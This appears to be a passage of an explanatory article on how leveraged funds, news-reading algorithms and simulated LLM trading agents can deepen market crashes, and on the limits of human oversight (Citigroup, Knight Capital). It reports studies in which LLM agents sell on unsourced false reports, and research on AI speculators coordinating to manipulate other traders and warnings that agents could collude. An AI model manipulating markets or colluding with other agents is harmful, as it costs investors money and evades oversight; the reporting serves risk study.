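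Garcia Seuma also tested whether the formula could predict how bad a fall would be, with a higher g beforehand leading to a larger amplification. He found no reliable relationship, although most of his tests had a more than 95 percent chance of detecting one of the predicted size. This result comes from one researcher's preprint, and for older falls he had to estimate the amount of forced selling indirectly. He suggests, plausibly, that an average taken before the fall gives little information about where the liquidation levels lie, and the price may pass through a gap between them or hit a cluster.

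A cascade can also restart after the borrowers have left the market. In early February 2026, with Bitcoin more than 50 percent below its October peak, Bloomberg's *Highest Crypto Volatility Since FTX Crash Shows Market Fragility* (2026) described brief rallies that attracted new buyers, who then had to sell when the price fell again. After each round, fewer people were willing to buy.

### Leveraged funds and the fall of November 2026

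A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises a multiple of a market's return each day. Suppose investors have $100 million in a fund that promises twice the return, so the fund holds $200 million of exposure to the market. If the market falls 5 percent, that exposure shrinks to $190 million and the investors' money to $90 million. The fund now needs only $180 million of exposure, so it has to sell $10 million.

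For a fund with investors' money A and a promised multiple L, a market fall of r requires sales of

L × (L − 1) × A × r

If the same fund promised three times the market's return, it would have to sell $30 million. A fund that promises the opposite of the market's return (L = −1) also has to sell $10 million, because its bet against the market has made money and it must increase the bet to match the larger fund. Both kinds of fund therefore sell after a fall and buy after a rise.

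They usually do this near the close of trading, because the promise covers the whole day's return. Other investors can estimate the amount in advance. Some may sell early, which brings the fall forward, while others may wait to buy, which softens it.

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology-heavy companies, fell 6.4 percent. Investors feared that the Democratic Party's victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of AI infrastructure. Ahmed, Sen and colleagues reported that day in the Reuters article *Phones 'explode' on Wall Street as 'steamroller' shows up* that the bank Nomura expected leveraged funds to sell about $47 billion of stocks into the close, which would be the second-largest amount in its data since 2006. If Nomura assumed a fall close to 6.4 percent, the funds would sell about $7 billion of stocks for every 1 percent the index fell.

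The $47 billion is a forecast made during the day, not a count of what the funds sold. *Minuszeichen in New York* (2026), a German market report, says the index closed at 26,629.81, just above its low of 26,606.43. That is consistent with heavy selling at the close, but it does not show who was selling. Hedge funds were also cutting their holdings. About an hour before the close, individual investors, who usually buy when prices drop, were on course for their largest day of selling in single stocks since the Covid crash. Analysts told Reuters that some investors were selling to get ahead of strategies that react to volatility.

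The fall was also broad. *QQQ (Invesco QQQ Trust)*, a Romanian analysis of a fund that tracks the index, reports that 87 of the index's shares fell and 14 rose. In Brogaard and colleagues' data, fast traders supplied the least support when shares fell together like this, but nothing published about the day so far tests whether they withdrew again.

Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 5* (2026) mentions AI agents, so the agents' activity that day is unknown. Retail agents probably had little effect on the index. Nomura expected leveraged funds to sell almost 30 times as much in one afternoon as Robinhood's customers had traded through agents since the launch. This comparison leaves out other brokers, as well as professional firms that may use LLMs without announcing it.

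### Algorithms that act on false news

Software that trades on news can start a fall as well as deepen it. A simple program scans headlines for certain words and sends a sell order within milliseconds, before anyone has checked the story. Programs that read only prices then respond to the drop caused by that order. An agent that reads both headlines and prices may treat the drop as confirmation of the headline, although the headline caused it.

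On 7 April 2025, while markets were falling over President Trump's new tariffs, a false report spread that he was considering a 90-day pause. US share prices jumped within minutes and dropped back after the White House denied it. Trading software was probably among the first buyers, but people were watching the same headlines, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone how much of the buying was automated.

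False good news can also make a later fall deeper. Anyone who borrowed to buy while the news was pushing the price up is close to forced liquidation once the price drops back. Some traders who had bet on a fall may also have had to close their bets at the top. They would otherwise have bought on the way down to take their profits, so fewer buyers are left.

Judging by the timing, this may have happened in cryptocurrency. The false report circulated shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, and in Garcia Seuma's data, Bitcoin fell most that day in the hour from 10:17 to 11:17. But he names the tariffs as the trigger and does not examine the false report, so the connection is only a possibility.

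An LLM agent is more likely than a keyword program to notice that a report names no source or contradicts what officials have said. But checking takes time, and the price may move before the agent finishes. An owner could require the agent to find a second report before trading, but in April 2025 established news outlets repeated the claim before withdrawing it. The agent would have needed to confirm that the second report came from a different source, not just a different publisher.

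## What happens when many AI agents trade the same stock?

A single agent that sells on a false report may lose its owner money, but it hardly moves the price of a large stock. If thousands of agents run on the same model and read the same report, they may all sell within minutes. This is correlated trading, in which many agents place similar orders at the same time because they share models, data or rules. It is an obvious worry with LLM agents because a few companies supply most of the models.

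In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a preprint from Texas A&M University, Wang and Saxena (2026) tried to measure the danger in two stages. They first recorded how three LLMs trade a single position, then let hundreds of simulated agents make the same decisions in one market.

### Three models and 300 shares

Wang and Saxena told each model that it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or Exxon Mobil, and asked for one order to buy, sell or hold. The model saw the recent prices, what the shares had cost and the price change over the last five minutes, which took one of nine values between a 6 percent fall and a 6 percent rise. The position was either new or 3 percent below its purchase price. In half the cases, the model also saw an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts. With three stocks, this makes 9 ×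 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 market snapshots, and each model answered every one three times.

When the report appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 100 percent. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the report, the three models reacted to price changes in quite different ways. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if the position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

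The wording of the report made little difference. Wang and Saxena tried a profit warning and a chief executive's resignation instead. They also gave Luna and DeepSeek a longer prompt in which analysts summarised the market and a risk manager urged caution. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. With the longer prompt and no bad news, they sold in only four or five.

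A careful person might also sell some shares on news of an SEC investigation. Selling everything on a report with no source is harder to defend, although the models could not look for a second report and had to answer with an order. Wang and Saxena also tested four hoaxes that had moved real share prices, each attributed to its original source.

| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
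|---|---|---|---|
| Fake press release about the technology company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Almost none | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost none | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon items needed confirmation, but it sold every time on the Emulex release, which in 2000 cut the company's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Press releases look official, so a model may act on them even if it treats tweets as unconfirmed.

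Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions when given the original Associated Press tweet, which mentioned Barack Obama. In most of the remaining decisions, it named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President", Gemini sold in 96 percent. With the original wording, it had apparently recalled the event rather than judged the claim, so a good result on a famous hoax is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a new one.

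### The simulated market

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour. The stock's true value stays at $100. Every second, the price changes by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

Here λ is the price impact of each share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the price has swung a lot in the past minute, which imitates the loss of liquidity in a crash. The simulation also includes "value traders", who know what the stock is worth. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

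These numbers give a simple estimate of how far steady selling pushes the price down. If others sell S shares a second, the fall stops when value traders are buying S shares a second as well, so

fall in dollars = S / 80

Wang and Saxena tested two sell-offs started by someone other than the agents. In the small one, someone sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The estimated fall was $2.50, and the simulated price fell by 2.6 percent. In the large one, someone sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The estimated fall was $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2 percent, close to the fall in the US flash crash of May 2010.

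Up to 800 simulated agents join this market, each with 300 shares that belong to a different owner. The agents decide at different moments, each once every four minutes because a well-known open-source trading agent took about that long. In most runs, no LLM is involved while the market is open. The agents buy or sell according to a table of probabilities, measured from an LLM's responses to similar conditions in the first stage.

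### From one headline to a crash

The false SEC report reaches 14 of every 15 agents and by itself lowers the price by 0.1 percent. Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5 percent below the true value as a flash crash. The results below are for agents that followed DeepSeek's decisions.

| Number of agents | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

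The rates for Luna and Gemini were within 8 percentage points of these. With 400 agents, the price fell by almost 10 percent on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2 percent of their holdings. In the run that Wang and Saxena plot, the price was back near $100 within minutes, but the agents had already sold. Anyone who had bet against the stock before posting the false report would have profited from those sales.

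Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, the same number as in the small sell-off, which lowered the price by only 2.6 percent. They lower the price more because they sell within about four minutes rather than ten, and each agent sells its 300 shares in a single order.

The second reason matters most in the smaller groups. If 200 agents sold at an even pace, the estimate above gives a fall of only about $2.90. Most runs with 200 agents still crashed, presumably because several large orders happened to arrive together when λ was already high. Two variations support this explanation. Runs with 200 agents never crashed when each agent split its sale into four orders, and they never crashed when λ stayed constant. For 400 agents selling at an even pace, the estimate is already about $5.80, and every run with 400 agents crashed in both variations.

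### Selling because the price fell

The agents could also deepen a fall without any false news. In the small sell-off, 300 DeepSeek agents turned a 2.6 percent dip into a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. It took 800 Gemini agents to do nearly the same, and Luna agents had no effect. The table shows the average deepest fall in the large sell-off.

| Agents in the market | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
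| None | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini | 10.8% |
| 200 DeepSeek | 13.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 17.3% |
| 800 DeepSeek | 23.7% |
| 400 DeepSeek, deciding every minute | 35.9% |

In the feedback formula, an increase from 9.2 to 17.3 percent gives a g of about 0.47, while g for the Luna agents is zero. The choice of model alone causes this difference, and an owner who picks a model from a menu cannot easily know about it.

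A single agent may be safer if it is faster, because it can sell sooner. But when all 400 agents decide every minute, they can sell their 120,000 shares at 2,000 a second instead of 500, and the value traders cannot keep up.

These figures depend on only nine answers for each combination of price change, position and headline. Wang and Saxena redrew the nine answers at random many times to see how much the figures would vary. The 17.3 percent figure mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent. But the share of small sell-offs that 800 Gemini agents turned into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so Gemini's results for selling on price alone should carry little weight.

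### Why halting worked and selling did not

Wang and Saxena tested a hard limit that stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of a full position. The agent keeps its shares. Code outside the model enforces the limit using the broker's prices. With this limit, 400 agents no longer deepened the large sell-off, and the small sell-off never averaged more than 3.3 percent.

A stop-loss at the same 3 percent had the opposite effect. In 400 of 450 runs, each wave of sales set off the next and the price lost more than half its value. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, before value traders could respond, the price would fall by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48 even at the lowest value of λ. The 50 runs without a collapse were probably those in which Luna agents faced the small sell-off, since a fall of 2.6 percent would not have triggered any agent's stop-loss.

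A collapse of that size is less likely on a real exchange. Owners buy at different prices and set their stop-losses at different levels, so their sales would be more spread out. The exchange would probably pause trading during such a sudden fall, and bargain hunters would outnumber the simulation's value traders. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because a stop-loss, unlike a halt, adds sales when there are already too many.

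An owner whose agent halts is left holding a stock that may keep falling, so Wang and Saxena also tested true news that cut the stock's value by 8 percent. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who had held on. Owners as a group were better off if their agents stopped, but one owner whose agent sells first while everyone else's agents halt might do even better. Each owner therefore has a reason to choose the stop-loss, even if everyone would be worse off when they all do.

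Even with the hard limit, the market still crashed after the false headline in about 6 percent of runs with 400 agents, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. Two other controls worked better against the false headline.

- An automatic freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for the LLM. It cut the average fall after the headline from about 9.6 to 1.1 percent. It also caused false alarms, about 0.6 an hour in a quiet market with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with 400 Gemini agents.
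- A rule that agents must find a second source before acting on a report removed the effect of the false headline completely, but did nothing about agents that sell because the price has fallen. It also has to work for nearly everyone. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, 88 percent of runs crashed.

Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published agent designs and found no loss limit or position limit outside the LLM, although US and EU rules already require comparable controls for conventional trading algorithms. The gap may be smaller in products, because these designs are research prototypes without the code to send orders to a broker. Brokers can also offer their own limits, as Robinhood does.

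### Why the exchange pause did not start

In Wang and Saxena's version of the trading halt that US exchanges use, the price cannot move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The false headline did not trigger a halt in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

Suppose a stock is steady at $100 and then falls by $2 a minute for four minutes, to $92. The average price over the last five minutes includes one minute at $100 and four minutes that average $96, so it is $96.80. The limit is 5 percent below that, at $91.96. The stock has lost 8 percent but is still four cents above the limit, because the average has fallen too.

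The pause did start in the large sell-off, about twice in each run. It reduced the damage, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2 to 12.9 percent. Some of their orders waited for trading to resume.

### How much of this would happen in a real market?

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on how liquid the stock is. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 percent, a drop they compare to that of a thinly traded stock. When they made the market more liquid, the number of agents needed grew roughly in proportion. With five times the liquidity, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run. They point out that this is about 1 percent of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026.

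But every simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock. The average agent account at Robinhood had traded only about $8,000 in total since the launch. About 5,600 accounts would each have to hold $8,000 of one stock to match the 1,500 simulated agents. That is nearly 4 percent of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, which is a lot for a little-known company. Stocks that many customers hold at once tend to be very liquid, so the same sales would move their prices much less.

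The agents' timing also affects the risk of a crash. The simulated agents all run on a four-minute cycle, unlike real ones. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of headline runs, although 600 still did so in 97 percent. Many real agents run far less often than once every ten minutes, and some have to wait for their owners to approve each order. But a feature that lets customers schedule an agent "every morning" could bring many orders together at the opening of trading.

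In headline runs, 200 agents split equally among the three models still crashed the market 92 percent of the time, since all three models tend to sell on the headline. Giving the agents different instructions helped more in small groups. When Wang and Saxena assigned them five kinds of owner, such as a long-term saver and a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4 percent of runs, though 400 still caused one in every run. The instructions could also make a sell-off worse. Luna ignores price falls by default, but when one in five agents in a group of 400 Luna agents had a "momentum trader" as its owner, the group deepened the large sell-off from 9.2 to 12.7 percent.

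Wang and Saxena tested whether the crashes after the headline occurred because a table of earlier answers had replaced a model that might respond differently as it watched a crash unfold. They had Luna make each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, much as before. This suggests that the table did not cause the crashes, though the test covered only one model and one kind of shock.

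The rest of the market is still artificial. The value traders know exactly what the stock is worth and never run out of money, which makes the market safer than a real one. But the agents cannot search for a correction, and nobody publishes one, which makes it more dangerous. It is hard to say whether these simplifications exaggerate the danger on balance. The experiment gives good reason to believe that agents can crash an illiquid stock by selling whole positions on the same news within a few minutes, but it does not show how many real agents that would take.

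### How alike are different models?

The experiment covers three models and a few kinds of news, but other studies reviewed by Wang and Saxena suggest that the similarity among LLMs extends further. One found correlated errors across more than 350 models, and another found that stock-price predictions from eight LLMs tended to move together. In a simulated market by Ross and colleagues, LLM traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike. If this pattern holds generally, more capable models will not solve the problem by themselves.

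The most striking figure comes from a prediction market, where ten LLM forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for this kind of comparison helps to explain what that means. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten forecasters to be worth 1.4, ρ has to be about 0.68. With that correlation, even a million of them would be worth fewer than 1.5. An owner who asks several such models for a second opinion gets very little extra information, although the agreement between them may feel reassuring.

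Agents with similar forecasts do not always make similar trades, since one may already have sold and another may have no cash. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which LLM agents were less coordinated but more unpredictable than reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The lower coordination is somewhat reassuring about mass selling, but LLM agents could still be coordinated enough to cause a crash. Their unpredictability also means that a firm can learn less from testing an agent in advance.

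Hansen and Lee's untuned agents did not herd either. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because each of Hansen and Lee's agents had a private signal, while Wang and Saxena's agents all read the same headline. Agents reacting to the same news can sell at the same moment even if each ignores what the others do.

A third simulation provides little evidence about LLM agents because its LLM never traded. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, used an LLM to suggest how four types of ordinary trader behave, such as how readily they cancel orders. The simulated market crashed in 17.6 percent of runs with those suggestions, compared with 0.8 percent when the researchers drew the settings from broad random ranges. They wanted to simulate Bitcoin crashes more realistically, and a higher crash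 rate was part of that aim.

### Agents that exploit other agents

So far, the danger has come from agents that react in the same way without coordinating. Wharton finance professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou studied AI traders that plan ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), they found that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

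Suppose several speculators know that a stock is worth $100 and that many other traders will sell if it drops to $97. The speculators can sell at $100, wait for those traders to push the price down to $92, and buy back at a profit. A single speculator may be too small to start the fall, so each has a reason to sell when the other speculators do.

Wang and Saxena's DeepSeek agents would be a natural target because they tend to sell after a large fall once their positions are losing money. Neither study tested the combination. But if it happened, an agent's predictable habits would cost its owner money even on days without a false headline or a large outside sale.

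### What central banks expect

The Bank of England has paid particular attention to these risks. Jonathan Hall is an external member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In May 2024, he discussed two ways firms using AI models might endanger financial stability (Hall, 2024, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, but he named herding as something to watch (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

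In January 2026 the committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct, of a "wait-and-see approach". Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Her letter said the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

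In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum that June, Breeden (2026) said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). She also said that the Bank of England and its partners were considering market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She was describing a possible future; investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

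The Bank is testing the idea with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In their simulation, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), LLM agents act as portfolio managers. The project's outline says the researchers want to compare these agents with rule-based ones, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, and see whether they amplify a shock. The comparison would fill a gap in Wang and Saxena's work, because a stop-loss or trend-following rule can also make hundreds of agents sell together. The project was still under way in June.

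Hall's tone had changed by November 2026, when he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning is consistent with what he said a year earlier, because he was then describing the present and was now describing what agents could do. Simulations provide evidence for his first two concerns. The third is plausible because automated firms in Brogaard and colleagues' data withdrew their support when many stocks fell at once, but those firms were not using LLMs.

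Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave the FPC's own assessment. It says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, and that shared technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the FPC thinks agents could speed up movements of money even when each works as intended. The committee thinks the most important parts of the financial system make limited use of agents, and it wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

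An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority gives some idea of how limited that use is. Of the 105 firms that answered it in full, 80 percent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Business Quarter reports that 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers all kinds of tasks, from customer service to trading, and describes only the firms that took part.

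US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has also warned about herding. He said in November 2026 that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour that disrupts markets, and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Barr and the Bank of England's officials were warning about what might happen, and none of them has attributed an actual crash to LLM agents.

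## Can a person step in in time?

An agent's owner can have a person approve each order before the agent sends it, watch the agent and stop it if something goes wrong, or set limits beforehand that code enforces. All three rely on human judgement, but they leave very different amounts of time for it.

| | What the person must notice | What the person must understand | What the person must do | Time |
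|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each order | An error in one request | Whether the order suits the plan and the market | Accept or refuse | A minute or more per order |
| Watching, with power to stop | Odd behaviour among many normal trades | Whether the agent is at fault or the market has moved | Stop the agent, cancel its orders, deal with what it holds | Minutes, if someone is looking |
| Setting limits in advance | Nothing at the moment of failure | Which sizes and losses are unacceptable | Choose the numbers and review them | Hours beforehand, after which code acts in a fraction of a second |

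### Sixty requests an hour

Suppose an agent sends its owner 60 requests an hour, and the owner needs 90 seconds for each one to read the order, check the price and the news, and compare the order with the plan. Reviewing them all takes 90 minutes, so even an owner who does nothing else has 20 requests waiting when the hour ends. If the requests arrive once a minute, the owner answers the sixtieth about half an hour after the agent sent it, and the price that justified it may no longer be available.

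On a quiet day, the same agent might send ten requests an hour, which take a person 15 minutes to answer. In a volatile market it has more to react to, so requests can pile up when delays are most expensive.

The owner can keep up by spending less time on each request. At ten seconds each, an hour's 60 requests take ten minutes. Hurrying will rarely seem to do harm. If one request in 500 is a serious mistake, the owner gets one about every eight hours, and approving everything unread would be right 99.8 percent of the time. Approval fatigue is the gradual shift from checking requests to approving them without reading them.

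A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it enough. A person may accept a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. An LLM agent may make people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, since it can produce a fluent argument for every order. The owner also sees the facts the agent selected, and looking for others takes most of the 90 seconds.

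### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped part of the order, and the software sent most of the rest after showing two confirmation prompts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, adds the firm's earlier history.

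The trader meant to sell $58 million of a share index, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader checked the size in only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

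At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with the first 18 visible without scrolling. Even at one second per line, reading the list would have taken almost 12 minutes. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the other 646 by clicking "Override soft warnings". The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price feed.

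The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Orders began reaching an execution algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both pop-ups within about 40 seconds.

A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped all the orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none. London's main value limit was $2 billion per stock. If the trader's $444 billion had been spread evenly over the 349 stocks, each order would have been worth about $1.3 billion, which is under that limit.

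Further automatic controls blocked seven orders and suspended 242 others after they had begun to trade. One control, which suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved 15 percent, suspended only eight orders. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent in the turbulent markets of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

The monitoring staff did not catch the error. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it normally watched clients' orders. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share prices fell, its staff rang other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

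The trader found the mistake by chance at 09:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They saw a large and growing bet against European shares where they expected the opposite. It took several attempts to cancel the order, and the selling fully stopped at 09:10:30. By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and one broad European index had briefly fallen just over 4 percent. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and later paid fines of about £62 million.

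This trader was checking their own typing and saw the number they were hoping to see. An owner approving an agent's order might be more sceptical, but would also have less idea of what the right number was. In either case, a long list of warnings with one button to dismiss them all is a poor safeguard, because dismissing serious warnings takes no more effort than dismissing minor ones.

The incident fits the description of automation bias, but it cannot show how common the problem is, because regulators publish notices about warnings that staff dismissed but not about all those they heeded. A firm could measure its own rate by planting a few deliberately bad requests among the agent's real ones and counting how many its staff approve. Code would keep the planted orders off the market. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The planted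 errors might also keep reviewers more alert by making mistakes less rare.

### Watching and waiting

Watching an agent takes fewer decisions than approving its orders, because the person acts only when something looks wrong. The size of an error then depends on how fast the agent trades and how long the person takes:

amount traded in error = trading pace × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

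At Citigroup, it took about ten minutes for anyone to notice a problem and another three and a half to find the error and cancel the order. If the algorithm sold at an even pace, it sold roughly $350 million of shares after the trader noticed the problem. The firm was fortunate that other controls had suspended most of the orders and that the algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, since a faster one could have sold far more in the same 14 minutes.

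The time to notice a failure is the hardest to shorten, because serious failures are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose an agent fails badly once a year and its alarm goes off wrongly twice a day. Over 250 trading days, the owner gets 500 false alarms and one real one. When code responds to the alarm, as in Wang and Saxena's automatic freeze, false alarms are only a nuisance, but a person would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

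Noticing is also not enough, as the US broker Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router ran out of control. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

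The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

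Staff had a chance to catch this before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, which left almost an hour and a half to find the fault, far more time than anyone had later. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them did not generally read them.

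After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. That account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions came from. The monitoring tool did not show each account's limits and raised no automatic alerts. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its figures became inaccurate.

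Knight's technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a natural step when trouble starts on the first day of an update. This left those servers running the old code too, so more customer orders triggered Power Peg.

The team needed a correct diagnosis to repair the router, but could have disconnected it without one. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect, and the SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance. Without it, staff have reason to hesitate, because disconnecting a major broker's router interrupts customers' orders and may prove unnecessary. A firm can decide when to disconnect before anyone is under pressure by adopting a rule such as "if we cannot explain this position within one minute, we disconnect".

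Even a one-minute rule would have been slow at Knight. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. The runaway orders left Knight with $6.65 billion of positions. At the average pace, its positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

A smaller incident at Citigroup shows that a quick response can also cause a loss. In May 2018, according to the PRA, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same number at the closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, before the closing auction ended. The monitoring software had not shown that the two orders belonged together, and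 staff noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price. The share price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

### What remains after the stop

Stopping an agent does not reverse the trades it has already made. When Knight's router stopped, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which the seller must later buy back.) Knight lost over $460 million on these positions. The loss depended both on the positions it had built up in 45 minutes of trading and on the prices at which it could close them.

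A retail owner can face a small version of this. Suppose an agent has bought 100 shares at $100, using $5,000 of the owner's money and a $5,000 loan, and has placed a stop-loss order at $95. The owner notices strange orders and presses the kill switch, which stops the agent and cancels its open orders. This may cancel the stop-loss too, while leaving the owner with the shares and the loan. If the price then drops to $80 while nobody is watching, the owner's stake is worth $3,000, a loss of 40 percent.

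Stopping can be worse when an agent trades in pairs. If the agent buys a volatile share and is stopped before it bets against the market to offset the risk, the owner is left with the share and no offsetting bet. The owner then has to place the second order or sell the share, perhaps in the same thin market that led them to stop the agent.

Selling everything automatically is not a safe alternative, because many owners may do it at once. A better switch could cancel orders that add risk, keep protective orders that reduce it, and tell the owner exactly what the account still holds. Someone would still have to decide what to do with those holdings.

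### What the rules require, and of whom

The main US rule on trading controls is the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. The EU's detailed standard, RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016). The table gives their requirements as originally adopted.

| | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that provide it to customers | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access, and general clearing members |
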